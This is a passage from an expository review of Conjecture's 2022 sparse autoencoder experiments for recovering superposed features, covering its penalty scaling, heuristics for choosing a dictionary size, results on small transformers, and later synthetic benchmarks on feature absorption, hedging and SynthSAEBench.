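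They were dividing the penalty by J but had left this out of the original description. Sharkey then added it and defended the division, arguing that without it, the size of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error would vary greatly with the size of the dictionary.

Dividing by a larger J weakens the penalty because the number of active elements in a correct code doesn't grow with J. Five features remain active however many elements are available, and their coefficients still add up to about 2.5. The table below shows the size of the effect, calculated with the conversion λ = αh/J.

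| Dictionary size relative to number of features | J | λ when α = 0.1 | α needed for λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 0.0125 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 0.00625 | 0.8 |

To keep the same penalty, α must grow in proportion to J, which gives a straight diagonal line on logarithmic scales. The division therefore explains most, and perhaps all, of what puzzled Steiner. It may also explain why MMCS fell slightly for larger dictionaries, since the researchers had unintentionally weakened the penalty.

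With 512 elements, the successful range of α corresponds to λ between 0.015 and 0.15. With eight times as many elements and α = 0.1, λ was 0.00625, well below that range, yet the autoencoder still recovered nearly all the features. Extra elements may make it easier for training to find the right directions, or they may simply raise MMCS by providing more candidates for each match. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

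In a later comment on Conjecture's post, Sharkey called the division "pretty silly" and said it had made good settings harder to find. He credited Logan Smith with noticing the problem during later work on language models. This mistake in parameterising the search does not undermine the evidence for recovery, because the researchers tried many combinations of α and J, and good ones still appeared on the map, along a diagonal.

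### Denoising instead of a penalty

An autoencoder can also learn sparse codes without an L1 penalty. A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct clean inputs from versions with random noise added. Earlier in 2022, Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found that this training leads to sparse features. Conjecture's team found that denoising autoencoders also recovered the ground-truth features, provided the noise had the right strength.

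A likely reason is that thresholds filter out noise. If the noise in each dimension has a standard deviation of σ, it also changes the inner product with any unit vector by about σ. An element that responded to every small positive value would add much of this noise to the reconstruction. With a negative bias several times larger than σ, the element responds only to features that stand out from the noise, and is inactive on most inputs.

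The researchers had hoped that a little noise would widen the range of acceptable L1 penalties, making a good value easier to find on real data. To their surprise, the amount of noise had little effect on the best penalty. The range of acceptable noise levels was also narrower than the range of acceptable penalties, and autoencoders trained with noise usually had a very slightly lower MMCS. They therefore left noise out of their other experiments to avoid tuning another sensitive setting.

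This comparison used simpler data, in which all features were equally common and uncorrelated, and a dictionary of the correct size. The result is good evidence that methods other than the L1 penalty can find the true features. It is unclear whether denoising would work as well with rare features.

### Two features per dimension

Several commenters thought the data contained too little superposition. Steiner said that twice as many features as dimensions seemed too few, and suggested varying the ratio. Lieberum called the ratio very favourable. He expected that features at this ratio would mostly form pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in Elhage and colleagues' small networks, instead of interfering strongly with many others.

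He soon qualified this, because Conjecture's features were random directions and so would not form opposite pairs. If 512 features form 256 opposite pairs at right angles to each other, each feature overlaps with only one other. The squares of its cosine similarities to all the others add up to 1, the lowest possible average for 512 features in 256 dimensions. For random directions like the toy features, the sum is about 2, or twice the minimum.

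This interference is still mild compared with what larger ratios would produce. Sharkey accepted that strongly interfering features were the right case to study for real networks, and thought strong interference probably explained much of the difference between the toy and language model results.

In January and February 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, raised the ratio of features to dimensions from two to eight, with 512 features in 64 dimensions. They also replaced the exponential decay in the features' frequencies with a power law. Under a power law, the percentage drop in frequency from one feature to the next gets smaller down the list instead of staying constant, so the last features needn't be so much rarer than their neighbours.

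At eight features per dimension, the squared overlaps of each feature add up to about 8, four times the earlier total. If five features were active on average, typical interference in the simple encoder described above would double to 0.16. A threshold of three times that level would remove about half of the active features, instead of a quarter.

The update shows recovery as a colour map over penalties and dictionary sizes, so readers can find good settings but can't compare the results closely with those of the first experiment. Sharkey and colleagues planned to go beyond eight features per dimension in later work. The new ratio of features to dimensions gives the harder test that commenters requested, but the update also changed the frequency distribution, so either change could explain any difference in the results.

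### Features made by hand

Greenblatt also asked why the researchers had chosen the feature directions themselves. They could have trained a small network to compress its inputs, as Elhage and colleagues did, and then tried to recover the features from the compressed vectors. They would still have known the true features, but training would have determined how the features were arranged.

Sharkey replied that the small networks seem to place their features approximately as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly as far apart and don't require training another large matrix. He also thought the trained version would still be unrealistic, because its inputs would be artificial lists of independent features.

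This is a reasonable defence of random directions as a first test. Nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular, and a few accidental overlaps don't matter much. But a trained network might do more than spread features out evenly, such as giving more space to important features or arranging features according to which ones occur together. Random directions have no such structure. After these comments, Sharkey said he was a bit less confident in the method, which might have lost some of the "naturalness" of features that a network arranges for itself.

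Greenblatt also suggested training a network that has to compute something with features in superposition, rather than only store them. Sharkey liked this as a middle ground between toy data and language models. Later layers of such a network would use the features, so researchers could compare the learned dictionary both with the true features and with what the network does with them.

More generally, Lieberum complained that the researchers hadn't explained which properties of real activations their assumptions were meant to imitate. He suggested starting from the measured distribution of activations in a language model. Sharkey agreed that this was a good idea, but he had avoided assumptions specific to MLP activations because the method should also work on the residual stream. Without measurements of real activations, it's hard to know which simplification matters when an autoencoder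 succeeds on toy data and fails on a network.

### Parallel work at Anthropic and the replications

Tristan Hume of Anthropic, a core contributor to Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition, commented that his team had recently also been training autoencoders by gradient descent to find sparse codes for activations. He said they had concentrated on making the method and its loss more robust and on extending it to real datasets.

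Their artificial data was simpler than Conjecture's, with uncorrelated and equally common features. They had also tried single-layer networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, but each direction can be displayed as an image, so the researchers could at least see whether it looked like a meaningful stroke or shape.

Hume's team measured recovery by the Euclidean distance between a true feature f and a learned feature d. For vectors of length 1, this gives the same information as cosine similarity, because the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(f, d). A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45. The distance also works for vectors of other lengths, but Hume liked that MMCS has an understandable scale from 0 to 1.

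Both teams had the same difficulty with real data. On artificial data, Anthropic saw clear "elbows" in the loss, bends in the curve that could help identify the right dictionary size. They hadn't found any on real data, and Hume considered this one of the important unsolved problems. He was interested in Conjecture's ways of choosing settings without ground truth, none of which his team had looked at. He later co-authored *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer.

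Anthropic's pilot is some independent evidence that the approach was promising, but Hume's comment contains no recovery scores. The 2023 replications tested the result more directly. In June, researchers outside Conjecture repeated the toy experiment and published their code, whereas Conjecture had kept its own code private. They compared their maps with the originals for recovery of the true features, the number of elements that never activate, and the similarity between dictionaries of different sizes. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the work.

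The June replication wasn't completely independent of the original, since Sharkey had answered questions and Peigné had supplied some of the code for generating data. An unrealistic assumption in the data would have carried over, but a bug in Conjecture's private training code probably would not have. It is therefore unlikely that a programming error explains the recovery of the 512 features.

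## Why were the 2022 results on a language model unclear?

With toy data, researchers can measure how well each autoencoder recovered the features and choose the settings with the best score. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers have to use indirect signs to choose the dictionary size and the strength of the L1 penalty.

Conjecture's team proposed three signs for choosing the dictionary size and the penalty coefficient α: the appearance of dead elements, flat stretches in the losses, and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They hoped that if some property of real activations made one sign misleading, they could detect the error from the other two. They first tested all three on the toy data, where the right dictionary size was 512 and α worked between about 0.03 and 0.3. When they then applied the signs to a small transformer, none gave a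 clear answer.

### Dead elements

A dead element is one that no longer activates on any input. The researchers counted an element as dead if it had not activated in the last 500 batches of toy data, or the last 3,000 batches of language model data.

Suppose a dictionary has already found every feature and has one element left over. Activating that element barely improves the reconstruction but adds to the L1 penalty, so training pushes its activation down. Once the ReLU gives zero for every input, the element receives no gradient and stays dead. While some features remain unfound, an extra element can reduce the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Dead elements should therefore start to appear when the dictionary becomes larger than the number of features.

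On toy data, dead elements appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong, but almost never in dictionaries with 512 or fewer elements. The largest dictionary without any dead elements had 512 elements, and the strongest penalty without any was α = 0.177. Both values were in the range where recovery was best.

This sign is less reliable on other data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained autoencoders with 4,096 elements on artificial data with 16,384 features. By the reasoning above, no element should have died, but dead elements seemed to explain why one type of autoencoder scored poorly when few elements were active at a time.

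### Flat stretches in the losses

As the researchers increased α on toy data, the reconstruction loss stayed roughly constant over a range of values and then jumped. The L1 loss also had a flat stretch before falling to zero when the penalty became so strong that no element activated. Feature recovery was good where the two flat stretches overlapped.

A likely reason is that an autoencoder with the correct features has no sparser code available, so a stronger penalty shrinks the coefficients only a little. In the toy data, increasing α from 0.03 to 0.1 would reduce the sum of a typical vector's coefficients only from about 2.46 to 2.38.

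When they also varied the dictionary size, the researchers took the logarithm of each loss, standardised it across all the autoencoders, and added the two results. On a map of this combined score, the contour lines had peaks where the penalty suited the dictionary size. Dictionaries that were too small had no peak, because any increase in sparsity made their reconstruction worse. But the researchers found it hard to read the right dictionary size from the map. Charlie Steiner called the plot "cursed" in a comment and asked whether one of the losses would be enough. Sharkey agreed that it was probably better to look at them separately. Another problem is that standardising makes each autoencoder's score depend on which other settings the researchers tried.

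### Agreement between dictionaries

The researchers reasoned that if two autoencoders start from different random weights and learn nearly the same directions, those directions are probably the true features, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. They measured agreement with MMCS, using the smaller dictionary in place of the true features.

In theory, agreement should peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size. Suppose dictionaries with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 elements all recover the 512 toy features, and any extra elements die pointing in unrelated directions. The 512-element dictionary then agrees perfectly with the larger ones. When we compare the 1,024-element dictionary with the 2,048-element one, half of its elements match perfectly and the other half match only at the chance level of about 0.21, so the average is about 0.61.

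The researchers expected dictionaries that are too small to have low agreement, because these dictionaries would learn blends of features or only the most common ones. Blends would lower the score, but a dictionary that learned the 256 most common features exactly would agree perfectly with every larger dictionary that contains them. Conjecture's team reported that agreement on toy data peaked where expected, although their map also shows high agreement for some dictionaries with half as many elements as features.

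Real activations may also have more than one right dictionary. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability researchers should prioritise consistent features, points out that sparse autoencoders learn different features in different training runs. If several dictionaries describe the activations equally well, two good ones could contain different features.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* said that the right number of features still seemed "non-obvious" despite these heuristics. It suggested choosing the dictionary that gives the simplest description of the activations. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it may allow sparser codes, which take less. On artificial data in 32 dimensions, dictionaries with the correct number of elements had the best trade-off between total information and reconstruction error. The update said that finding the same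 pattern in real activations would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

### The 31-million-parameter transformer

For their test on real activations, Conjecture's team trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream and 1,024 hidden neurons in each MLP layer. The team decomposed the MLP activations with dictionaries of up to 102,400 elements, and reported mainly on the second layer because the others gave roughly similar results.

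No dead elements appeared, even in the largest dictionaries. The loss map again had a diagonal boundary where the penalty became too strong, but no obvious peaks. It had a flat region around 32,000 elements, and the combined loss dropped sharply at about 1,024 elements. That drop may have nothing to do with features, because a dictionary with fewer elements than the activation vectors have dimensions can't reconstruct every direction. We would expect an improvement there whatever the vectors contained.

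Agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. There was a faint band of higher agreement, similar to one in the toy results, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it ended before 102,400 elements.

If the elements were random directions drawn uniformly from the 1,024-dimensional space, the closest of 102,400 such directions to any given element would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with it. A similarity of 0.4 is therefore far above chance.

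But real activations do not point equally in all directions. This transformer's activation function, GELU, can give large positive values but never goes below about −0.17, so the activation vectors lie mostly on one side of the space. Two random directions whose entries are all positive typically have a cosine similarity of 0.64, even without shared features. Activations may also vary much more along some directions than others. If the elements were effectively confined to about 100 of the 1,024 dimensions, the chance level would be about 0.4. A fairer baseline would be the agreement between dictionaries trained on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the measured 0.4 reflects shared features.

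As with the toy data, the average could hide good matches. With a chance level of 0.14, the average would be 0.4 if 30% of the elements had perfect matches and the rest had only chance matches. *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (June 2023) found this kind of split in another small transformer, whose MLP layers had 128 neurons. Many elements had a nearly perfect match in a larger dictionary, while most of the others scored around 0.3, about what random directions would give. More than 90% of the elements in a 256-element dictionary had close matches, compared with less than 25% in a 4,096-element one. The larger dictionary still had more elements with close matches in total, so a lower average didn't mean that it contained fewer repeatable directions.

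### The claim of more than 100,000 features

On toy data, dead elements appeared once the dictionary had more elements than there were features. None appeared on the transformer with 102,400 elements, so Conjecture's team suggested that the transformer might have more features than that. That would be over 400 features for each of the residual stream's 256 dimensions, compared with two in the toy data. The team called the result "very weak, tentative evidence" and told readers to take the plot "with a very heavy pinch of salt". They also noted that so many features might not be surprising, since the transformer's vocabulary contained 50,304 tokens.

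The claim depends on extra elements dying in a real network as they did in the toy data, but there are several reasons why they might stay active:

- The autoencoders may not have trained for long enough. An unnecessary element needs time to die, and Sharkey acknowledged that larger dictionaries take longer to converge.
- Real activations may contain noise, and extra elements can reduce the loss by fitting it. The researchers had about 15 million activation vectors, or 146 for each element of the largest dictionary. They reported losses only on the training data, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from fitting noise.
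- Because of the division by dictionary size, the same α gave a penalty 100 times weaker with 102,400 elements than with 1,024. They tried many values of α, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

One commenter suggested testing for false positives by training autoencoders on data that clearly has few features, such as random points in a square. If large dictionaries trained on that data also had no dead elements, then the lack of dead elements in dictionaries trained on the transformer's activations would not be evidence of many features. Sharkey said he would be curious to see the results.

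More recent work shows how strongly dead elements depend on the shape of the data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical autoencoders on several kinds of model. Almost no elements died on GPT-2, but more than 70% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The difference came mainly from the average activation vector, μ. Before training, an element's input on a vector x is

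w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where w is its row of encoder weights. The first term is the same for every input. If it is strongly negative, the varying second term can never bring the total above zero, and the element is dead from the start.

Simon and colleagues define γ as the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the varying term is Gaussian and elements are tested on 100,000 inputs, the expected share that are dead at initialisation for this reason is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share doesn't depend on the number of features. It is about 1 in 100,000 for γ = 1, but 39% for γ = 15, which is roughly AlphaFold3's γ.

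They trained autoencoders without dead elements on every language model they tried. Most of their experiments used autoencoders that keep a fixed number of active elements instead of applying an L1 penalty, so the comparison with Conjecture's is indirect. Even so, the result gives good reason to doubt that an autoencoder without dead elements shows that a small language model has more than 100,000 features.

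The figure of 400 features per dimension is also doubtful because the dictionaries decomposed MLP activations. These have 1,024 dimensions, so 102,400 elements would mean 100 features per dimension. The MLP layer does compute its activations from the 256-dimensional residual stream, but it can create features that aren't present in its input. Conjecture's post is also inconsistent about its data. Most of it describes decomposing MLP activations, but the passage on costs mentions storing "residual stream vectors of size 256". Perhaps the researchers stored the residual stream and calculated the MLP activations from it as needed.

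In a later comment on Conjecture's post, Sharkey wrote that he regretted giving a specific number. He thought many people had read too much into it despite the qualifications. The misunderstanding might not have arisen, he thought, if the team had left out the figure or the language model results. He called those results "underwhelming" and strongly suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained. If he was right, the 100,000 figure isn't even a reliable lower bound, because training may have ended before unnecessary elements died.

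### Possible explanations and the cost

Conjecture's team listed several possible reasons why the results on the transformer differed from those on toy data. The dictionaries might have been too small, or their elements might still have been changing even though the losses had nearly stopped falling. The other reasons concerned the data.

One was background noise, which the researchers proposed to imitate by adding random vectors to the toy data. Another was that a real feature might not have a fixed direction. For example, a feature for units of distance might point in slightly different directions in recipes and in travel writing. An autoencoder could then use several elements to cover the range, which would keep extra elements alive. Two autoencoders could also divide the range differently, which would lower their agreement. The researchers suggested testing this by slightly changing a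 toy feature's direction each time it appeared.

The toy data also had only two features per dimension, and the researchers suspected that its correlations and differences in frequency were unrealistic. Its feature directions had both positive and negative entries, whereas MLP activations are usually positive. A commenter from Lieberum's team suggested that the transformer may also have been too small, or trained too briefly, to develop clean features in superposition.

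Many of these explanations predict the same results. A dictionary that is too small, one that needs more training, and one that is fitting noise could each have no dead elements and low agreement with other dictionaries. To narrow down the causes, the researchers suggested training a transformer on a simple algorithmic task. Such a task should need fewer features than natural language and let them estimate how sparse those features are.

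Conjecture's team also worried that the method would take too much compute. An autoencoder with 102,400 elements for these activations has about 210 million weights, nearly seven times as many as the whole transformer, and it decomposes only one layer. If larger models had as many features per dimension, extracting them might take more compute than training the models. The method might then be useless for the most capable models, especially for inspecting a model repeatedly during training. The team wrote that building models without superposition, an alternative that Elhage and colleagues had discussed, looked "increasingly attractive".

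### A much smaller transformer

In January and February 2023, Sharkey and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much smaller transformer and with toy data that had more superposition.

| | December 2022 | January–February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer layers | 6 | 6 |
| Residual stream width | 256 | 16 |
| MLP width | 1,024 | 64 |
| Toy features | 512 | 512 |
| Toy data dimensions | 256 | 64 |
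| Toy features per dimension | 2 | 8 |
| Decline in toy feature frequency | Exponential | Power law |

The plots for the toy data and the transformer now looked much more alike. The plots showed only dead elements and agreement between dictionaries, because the researchers had dropped the combined loss score. Sharkey later said there was no theoretical reason for dropping it, but that of the three measures, it had been the hardest to use to distinguish full recovery from partial recovery.

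The researchers very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per MLP dimension. This is far below the 100 per dimension implied by the earlier claim. The estimate was based on indirect signs, and the transformer was so small that it may represent language quite differently from a larger one.

Sharkey and colleagues also read the text that most strongly activated a random sample of 31 dictionary elements. Some elements had a clear theme. Element 591 was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", element 60 on Greek letters, and element 570 on the 9 in dates such as 1950. The researchers marked six elements as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, including one active on both abbreviations for equations and parts of words about the brain. Their descriptions of at least five others also included things with no obvious connection, such as the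 word "parking" and the token "Im". They thought another element might be broken or dead.

That leaves 19 elements, or 61% of the sample, which is close to the researchers' estimate that about 600 elements in total were easy to label. But some of the 19 had only vague descriptions, such as "(Kind of) scientific nouns?". The researchers hadn't yet compared the elements with individual neurons or random directions, so the sample doesn't show that the dictionary was easier to interpret than the neurons it came from. They listed this comparison among their next steps.

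When they released the results in April, the researchers said they suspected that the earlier mismatch came from severely undertrained autoencoders. The new results are consistent with this, since a smaller transformer probably has fewer features and so needs smaller dictionaries, which train faster. But the earlier dictionaries might have been too small, and a smaller transformer would solve that problem too. The toy data had also become more realistic, which might partly explain why the plots look more alike. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

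The smaller model's result counts against explanations that apply to every transformer. Its MLP activations presumably also tended to be positive, so their sign alone probably didn't cause the earlier mismatch. The evidence against noise and variable feature directions is weaker, because a transformer with a 16-dimensional residual stream may have simpler features than one with 256 dimensions.

The researchers could have tested for undertraining by training dictionaries of the same sizes on the same transformer for longer. If elements then began to die and agreement rose well above 0.4, undertraining would have been at least part of the problem. In June, other researchers tried training dictionaries for longer on the transformer with 128 MLP neurons. Agreement between dictionaries rose, but so slowly that they couldn't tell whether the larger dictionaries would ever fully converge.

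## Does recovery survive more realistic synthetic features?

In the 2022 toy data, features were almost uncorrelated, and none depended on another. The dictionaries that recovered them had at least as many elements as features. Language models probably don't meet any of these conditions, so later researchers built artificial data with correlated and hierarchical features. They also trained autoencoders with fewer elements than features, or with the wrong number of elements active at a time. Because they knew the true features, they could see which changes made recovery fail.

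### Features that always occur together

As in the earlier merging example, a single element can replace two orthogonal features that always occur together at strength 1. It reconstructs the data exactly with an L1 penalty of 1.41 instead of 2, so the wrong dictionary scores better on the objective however weak the penalty is. Replacing the L1 penalty wouldn't solve the problem because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together without additional assumptions.

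Few features are likely to be this closely linked. A more common case is a general feature that is present whenever a more specific one is. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, but most words that start with S are not "short".

Call the general feature f₀ and the specific one f₁. With the true dictionary, the penalty is 1 when f₀ occurs alone and 2 when both occur. If the second element points along f₀ + f₁ instead of f₁, it can represent the pair by itself, so the first element only needs to be active when f₀ occurs alone. The penalty for the pair falls to 1.41, and reconstruction is still perfect.

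Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption. They produced it with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, all of strength 1, and an autoencoder with four elements. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs, and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs. The element for feature 1 now pointed along f₀ + f₁, and the element for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was present. The autoencoder still recovered features 2 and 3, which remained independent.

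In this data, absorption lowers the average penalty for the two linked features from 0.30 to 0.27. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.00003, but absorption doesn't increase the reconstruction error, so even a tiny penalty gives it a lower total loss.

The learned dictionary would still get a good MMCS of 0.93, because three features have exact matches and the fourth has a match of 0.71. But the element for feature 0 misses a fifth of that feature's occurrences, even though its direction is exactly right. Someone who took the element's inactivity to mean that feature 0 was absent would be wrong in those cases.

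According to the post *toy models of feature absorption in saes*, absorption can happen even without a strict hierarchy, when the specific feature sometimes occurs alone, depending on the strength of the penalty. An element along f₀ + f₁ can't reconstruct f₁ alone, so absorption lowers the penalty but adds some reconstruction error. The post also describes partial absorption, in which the general element activates weakly instead of not at all. This happens when feature strengths vary. If f₀ has strength 1.2 and f₁ has strength 1, the combined element can supply 1 of each, leaving 0.2 of f₀ for the general element.

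The general element needs encoder weights with a negative f₁ component to stay inactive when f₁ is present, while its decoder direction is f₀. Tying the encoder and decoder to the same direction prevents this difference and seemed to solve absorption in toy models. However, *Broken Latents* reports that tied autoencoders also fail if they have fewer elements than there are features.

### Dictionaries of the wrong size

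A dictionary with spare elements can get a lower penalty than the true dictionary by adding elements for combinations of features, even if those features are independent. Suppose it has elements for "red" and "triangle" and adds one for "red triangle". The penalty when both features occur falls from 2 to 1.41, and the penalty when either occurs alone stays at 1. For the autoencoders trained on the 2022 data, this would have lowered the penalty only slightly, because two features of average frequency would occur together on only about one vector in 10,000.

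Dictionaries that are too small have a different problem, which is that a single element can mix features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder with one element on two features with orthogonal directions f₁ and f₂. Ideally, the element would represent only one feature. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, the element pointed mostly along f₁ but had a component about a quarter as large along f₂.

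This happens because tilting the element towards f₂ lowers the average error. In this experiment, f₁ was active on 25% of inputs and f₂ on 5%. An element that points exactly along f₁ always misses f₂, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting it makes the reconstruction slightly worse when f₁ occurs alone but recovers part of f₂ when both occur. If the encoder and decoder share one direction and have no bias, the best tilt includes 0.24 times as much f₂ as f₁, close to what the researchers found, and reduces the average error to 0.038.

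The researchers call this hedging, and it can happen without a hierarchy. When the two features were positively correlated but could each occur alone, the single element mixed them under a weak penalty, but not under a penalty 100 times stronger. When the features were negatively correlated, the element included a negative amount of f₂, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this. In both cases, an autoencoder with two elements recovered the features correctly. In these small models, ordinary correlation interfered with recovery only when the dictionary was too small, while a hierarchy did so even when the dictionary was large enough.

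| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Elements in the dictionary | One for each feature | Too few to cover both features |
| Encoder and decoder | Affected differently | Affected in the same way |
| Larger dictionary | Makes it worse | Makes it better |

This makes it hard to choose a dictionary size. Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to reduce absorption by training nested groups of elements. Each group has to reconstruct the input by itself, so the early elements can't leave gaps for later ones to fill. But the smallest group is in effect a very small dictionary, so it suffers from hedging.

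The two errors partly cancel because hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general element's encoder and absorption subtracts it. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, Chanin and colleagues got a nearly perfect dictionary by giving the inner group's loss a weight of 0.25. They could recognise the right weight because they knew the true features. They also show that a single weight can't always balance the errors for every feature.

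### The wrong number of active elements

Many recent autoencoders have no L1 penalty, and researchers instead set the average number of elements active at a time. This avoids shrinkage, but *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that setting this number below the true one leads to wrong features even when the dictionary is the right size.

Their smallest example had five orthogonal features, with two active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. They started an autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active elements on average, and training moved it away from that solution. The elements for the other four features each gained some of the first feature's direction. With negative correlations, they gained a negative amount of it. In a language model, this could mean that an element for French poetry contains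 a negative amount of "Harry Potter", only because the two topics rarely occur together.

They then used 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active. The autoencoder recovered all the features when it could use 11 elements. With 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly. With 5, every element was wrong to some degree, but this dictionary reconstructed the data better than the true one could under the same limit, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. If a dictionary can't use enough elements to represent every active feature, it reconstructs the data better when its elements each contain parts of several features.

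A better optimiser wouldn't fix this, because the researchers prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. The starting number of active elements also matters. Autoencoders that started with 20 and gradually moved down to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started with 2 and moved up to 11 kept many incorrect ones.

Conjecture's team used an L1 penalty, which controls the number of active elements only indirectly, but a strong L1 penalty also makes the autoencoder use too few elements. The mixing in these later experiments follows the correlations between features. Conjecture's features were nearly uncorrelated, which may be one reason a tenfold range of penalties worked.

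For real networks, where nobody knows the true number, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary elements. Elements that contain parts of the same features overlap more, and in the toy model the average was lowest at 11 active elements. The toy model was a favourable case because its true features didn't overlap at all. They consider the measure more reliable for ruling out numbers that are clearly too low than for finding the exact one.

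### What a single encoder pass can infer

An autoencoder can also have the right dictionary and still compute the wrong coefficients. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder can't always find the best sparse code. They also ran two experiments that separate computing the coefficients from learning the dictionary, using their synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions.

In one experiment, they trained encoders directly on the true coefficients, so there was no dictionary to learn. Adding a layer of 1,024 hidden units to the standard encoder raised its average correlation with the true coefficients by about 0.1. In the other, they supplied the true dictionary and trained only the encoder. Encoders with a hidden layer again beat the standard one, this time by nearly 10%, and optimising the coefficients separately for each input did best. The gap was larger with 1,000 features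 in 200 dimensions, so it isn't just a result of the small scale. *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also reports that the gap persists across different amounts of data, numbers of dimensions and levels of sparsity.

O'Neill and colleagues note that their main tests used uncorrelated features, with a constant number active at a time. Their results show that better inference helps when the data fit the sparse coding model and the dictionary has an element for each feature. A larger benchmark, with more realistic features and a dictionary that lacked an element for each one, gave a different result for one of the more powerful encoders.

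### A benchmark with 16,384 features

SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, combines correlation, hierarchy and superposition in one dataset. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature is active on about 40% of vectors and the rarest on about 0.05%.

The researchers create correlations by drawing a set of correlated normal variables for each vector and activating every feature whose variable exceeds a threshold. This correlates the activations directly, whereas Conjecture's method correlated only the probabilities. The correlations are still weak. Given the published settings, the underlying variables for a typical pair of features should have a correlation of about 0.05 in absolute value.

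The hierarchy is much stronger. It contains 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, and every feature above the bottom level has four more specific ones directly below it. A feature can be active only when the one above it is, and at most one of the four can be active at a time, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

| | Conjecture, December 2022 | SynthSAEBench, 2026 |
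|---|---|---|
| Features | 512 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 256 | 768 |
| Features per dimension | 2 | 21 |
| Average active features | 5 | 34 |
| Dictionary elements per feature | 1 to 8 in the successful runs | 0.25 |
| Hierarchy | No | Yes |

Overlap between features depends on the number of dimensions as well as the number of features per dimension. SynthSAEBench has 21 features per dimension, far more than Conjecture's 2022 data, but its features overlap less when measured by how similar each one is to its closest neighbour. The average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench and about 0.20 for 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. The number of features per dimension is therefore a poor guide to how hard they are to separate.

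### Matching each element to one feature

With MMCS, one learned element can be the closest match for several features. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions f₁ and f₂, and the dictionary contains one element halfway between them and another at right angles to both. The halfway element has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each feature, so the MMCS is 0.71, although the dictionary contains neither feature and its other element doesn't match either one at all.

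SynthSAEBench uses a stricter score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). An algorithm pairs each element with a different feature to maximize total similarity, and the MCC is the average similarity of the pairs. In the example, only one feature can be paired with the halfway element. The other is paired with the useless element, with a similarity of 0, so the MCC is 0.35. Duplicates also lower the score when the dictionary has no spare elements, because the second copy has to be paired with a different feature.

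Like MMCS, one-to-one matching would leave the surplus elements in Conjecture's largest dictionaries out of the score. SynthSAEBench therefore also finds the closest feature to each element and reports the number of distinct features found as a percentage of the number of elements.

The researchers also measure whether elements are active on the right inputs, which neither score does. They treat each element as a detector for its closest feature and calculate F1, which combines precision and recall.

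### Better reconstruction and worse features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 elements, on 200 million vectors. They varied the average number of active elements from 15 to 45 and repeated each setting five times. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best, with a maximum F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the vectors poorly. Allowing more active elements increased recall but reduced precision.

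For comparison, the researchers trained logistic regression probes to detect the 4,096 most common features, and the probes had an average F1 of 0.974. The probes had the advantage of learning from the correct labels, and the researchers chose a threshold for each feature to maximise its F1. But a probe only compares a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a threshold, which is almost the same calculation as a standard encoder performs for one element. A one-pass encoder with the right weights could therefore detect these features nearly as well. The limits that O'Neill and colleagues proved apply to estimating all the coefficients correctly, and they can't explain most of this gap in detection. The more likely cause is that training didn't produce the right weights.

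The most accurate reconstructions came from matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose elements one at a time:

1. Find the element with the largest inner product with the vector.
2. Subtract that element's contribution.
3. Repeat with what remains, until the allowed number of steps is complete.

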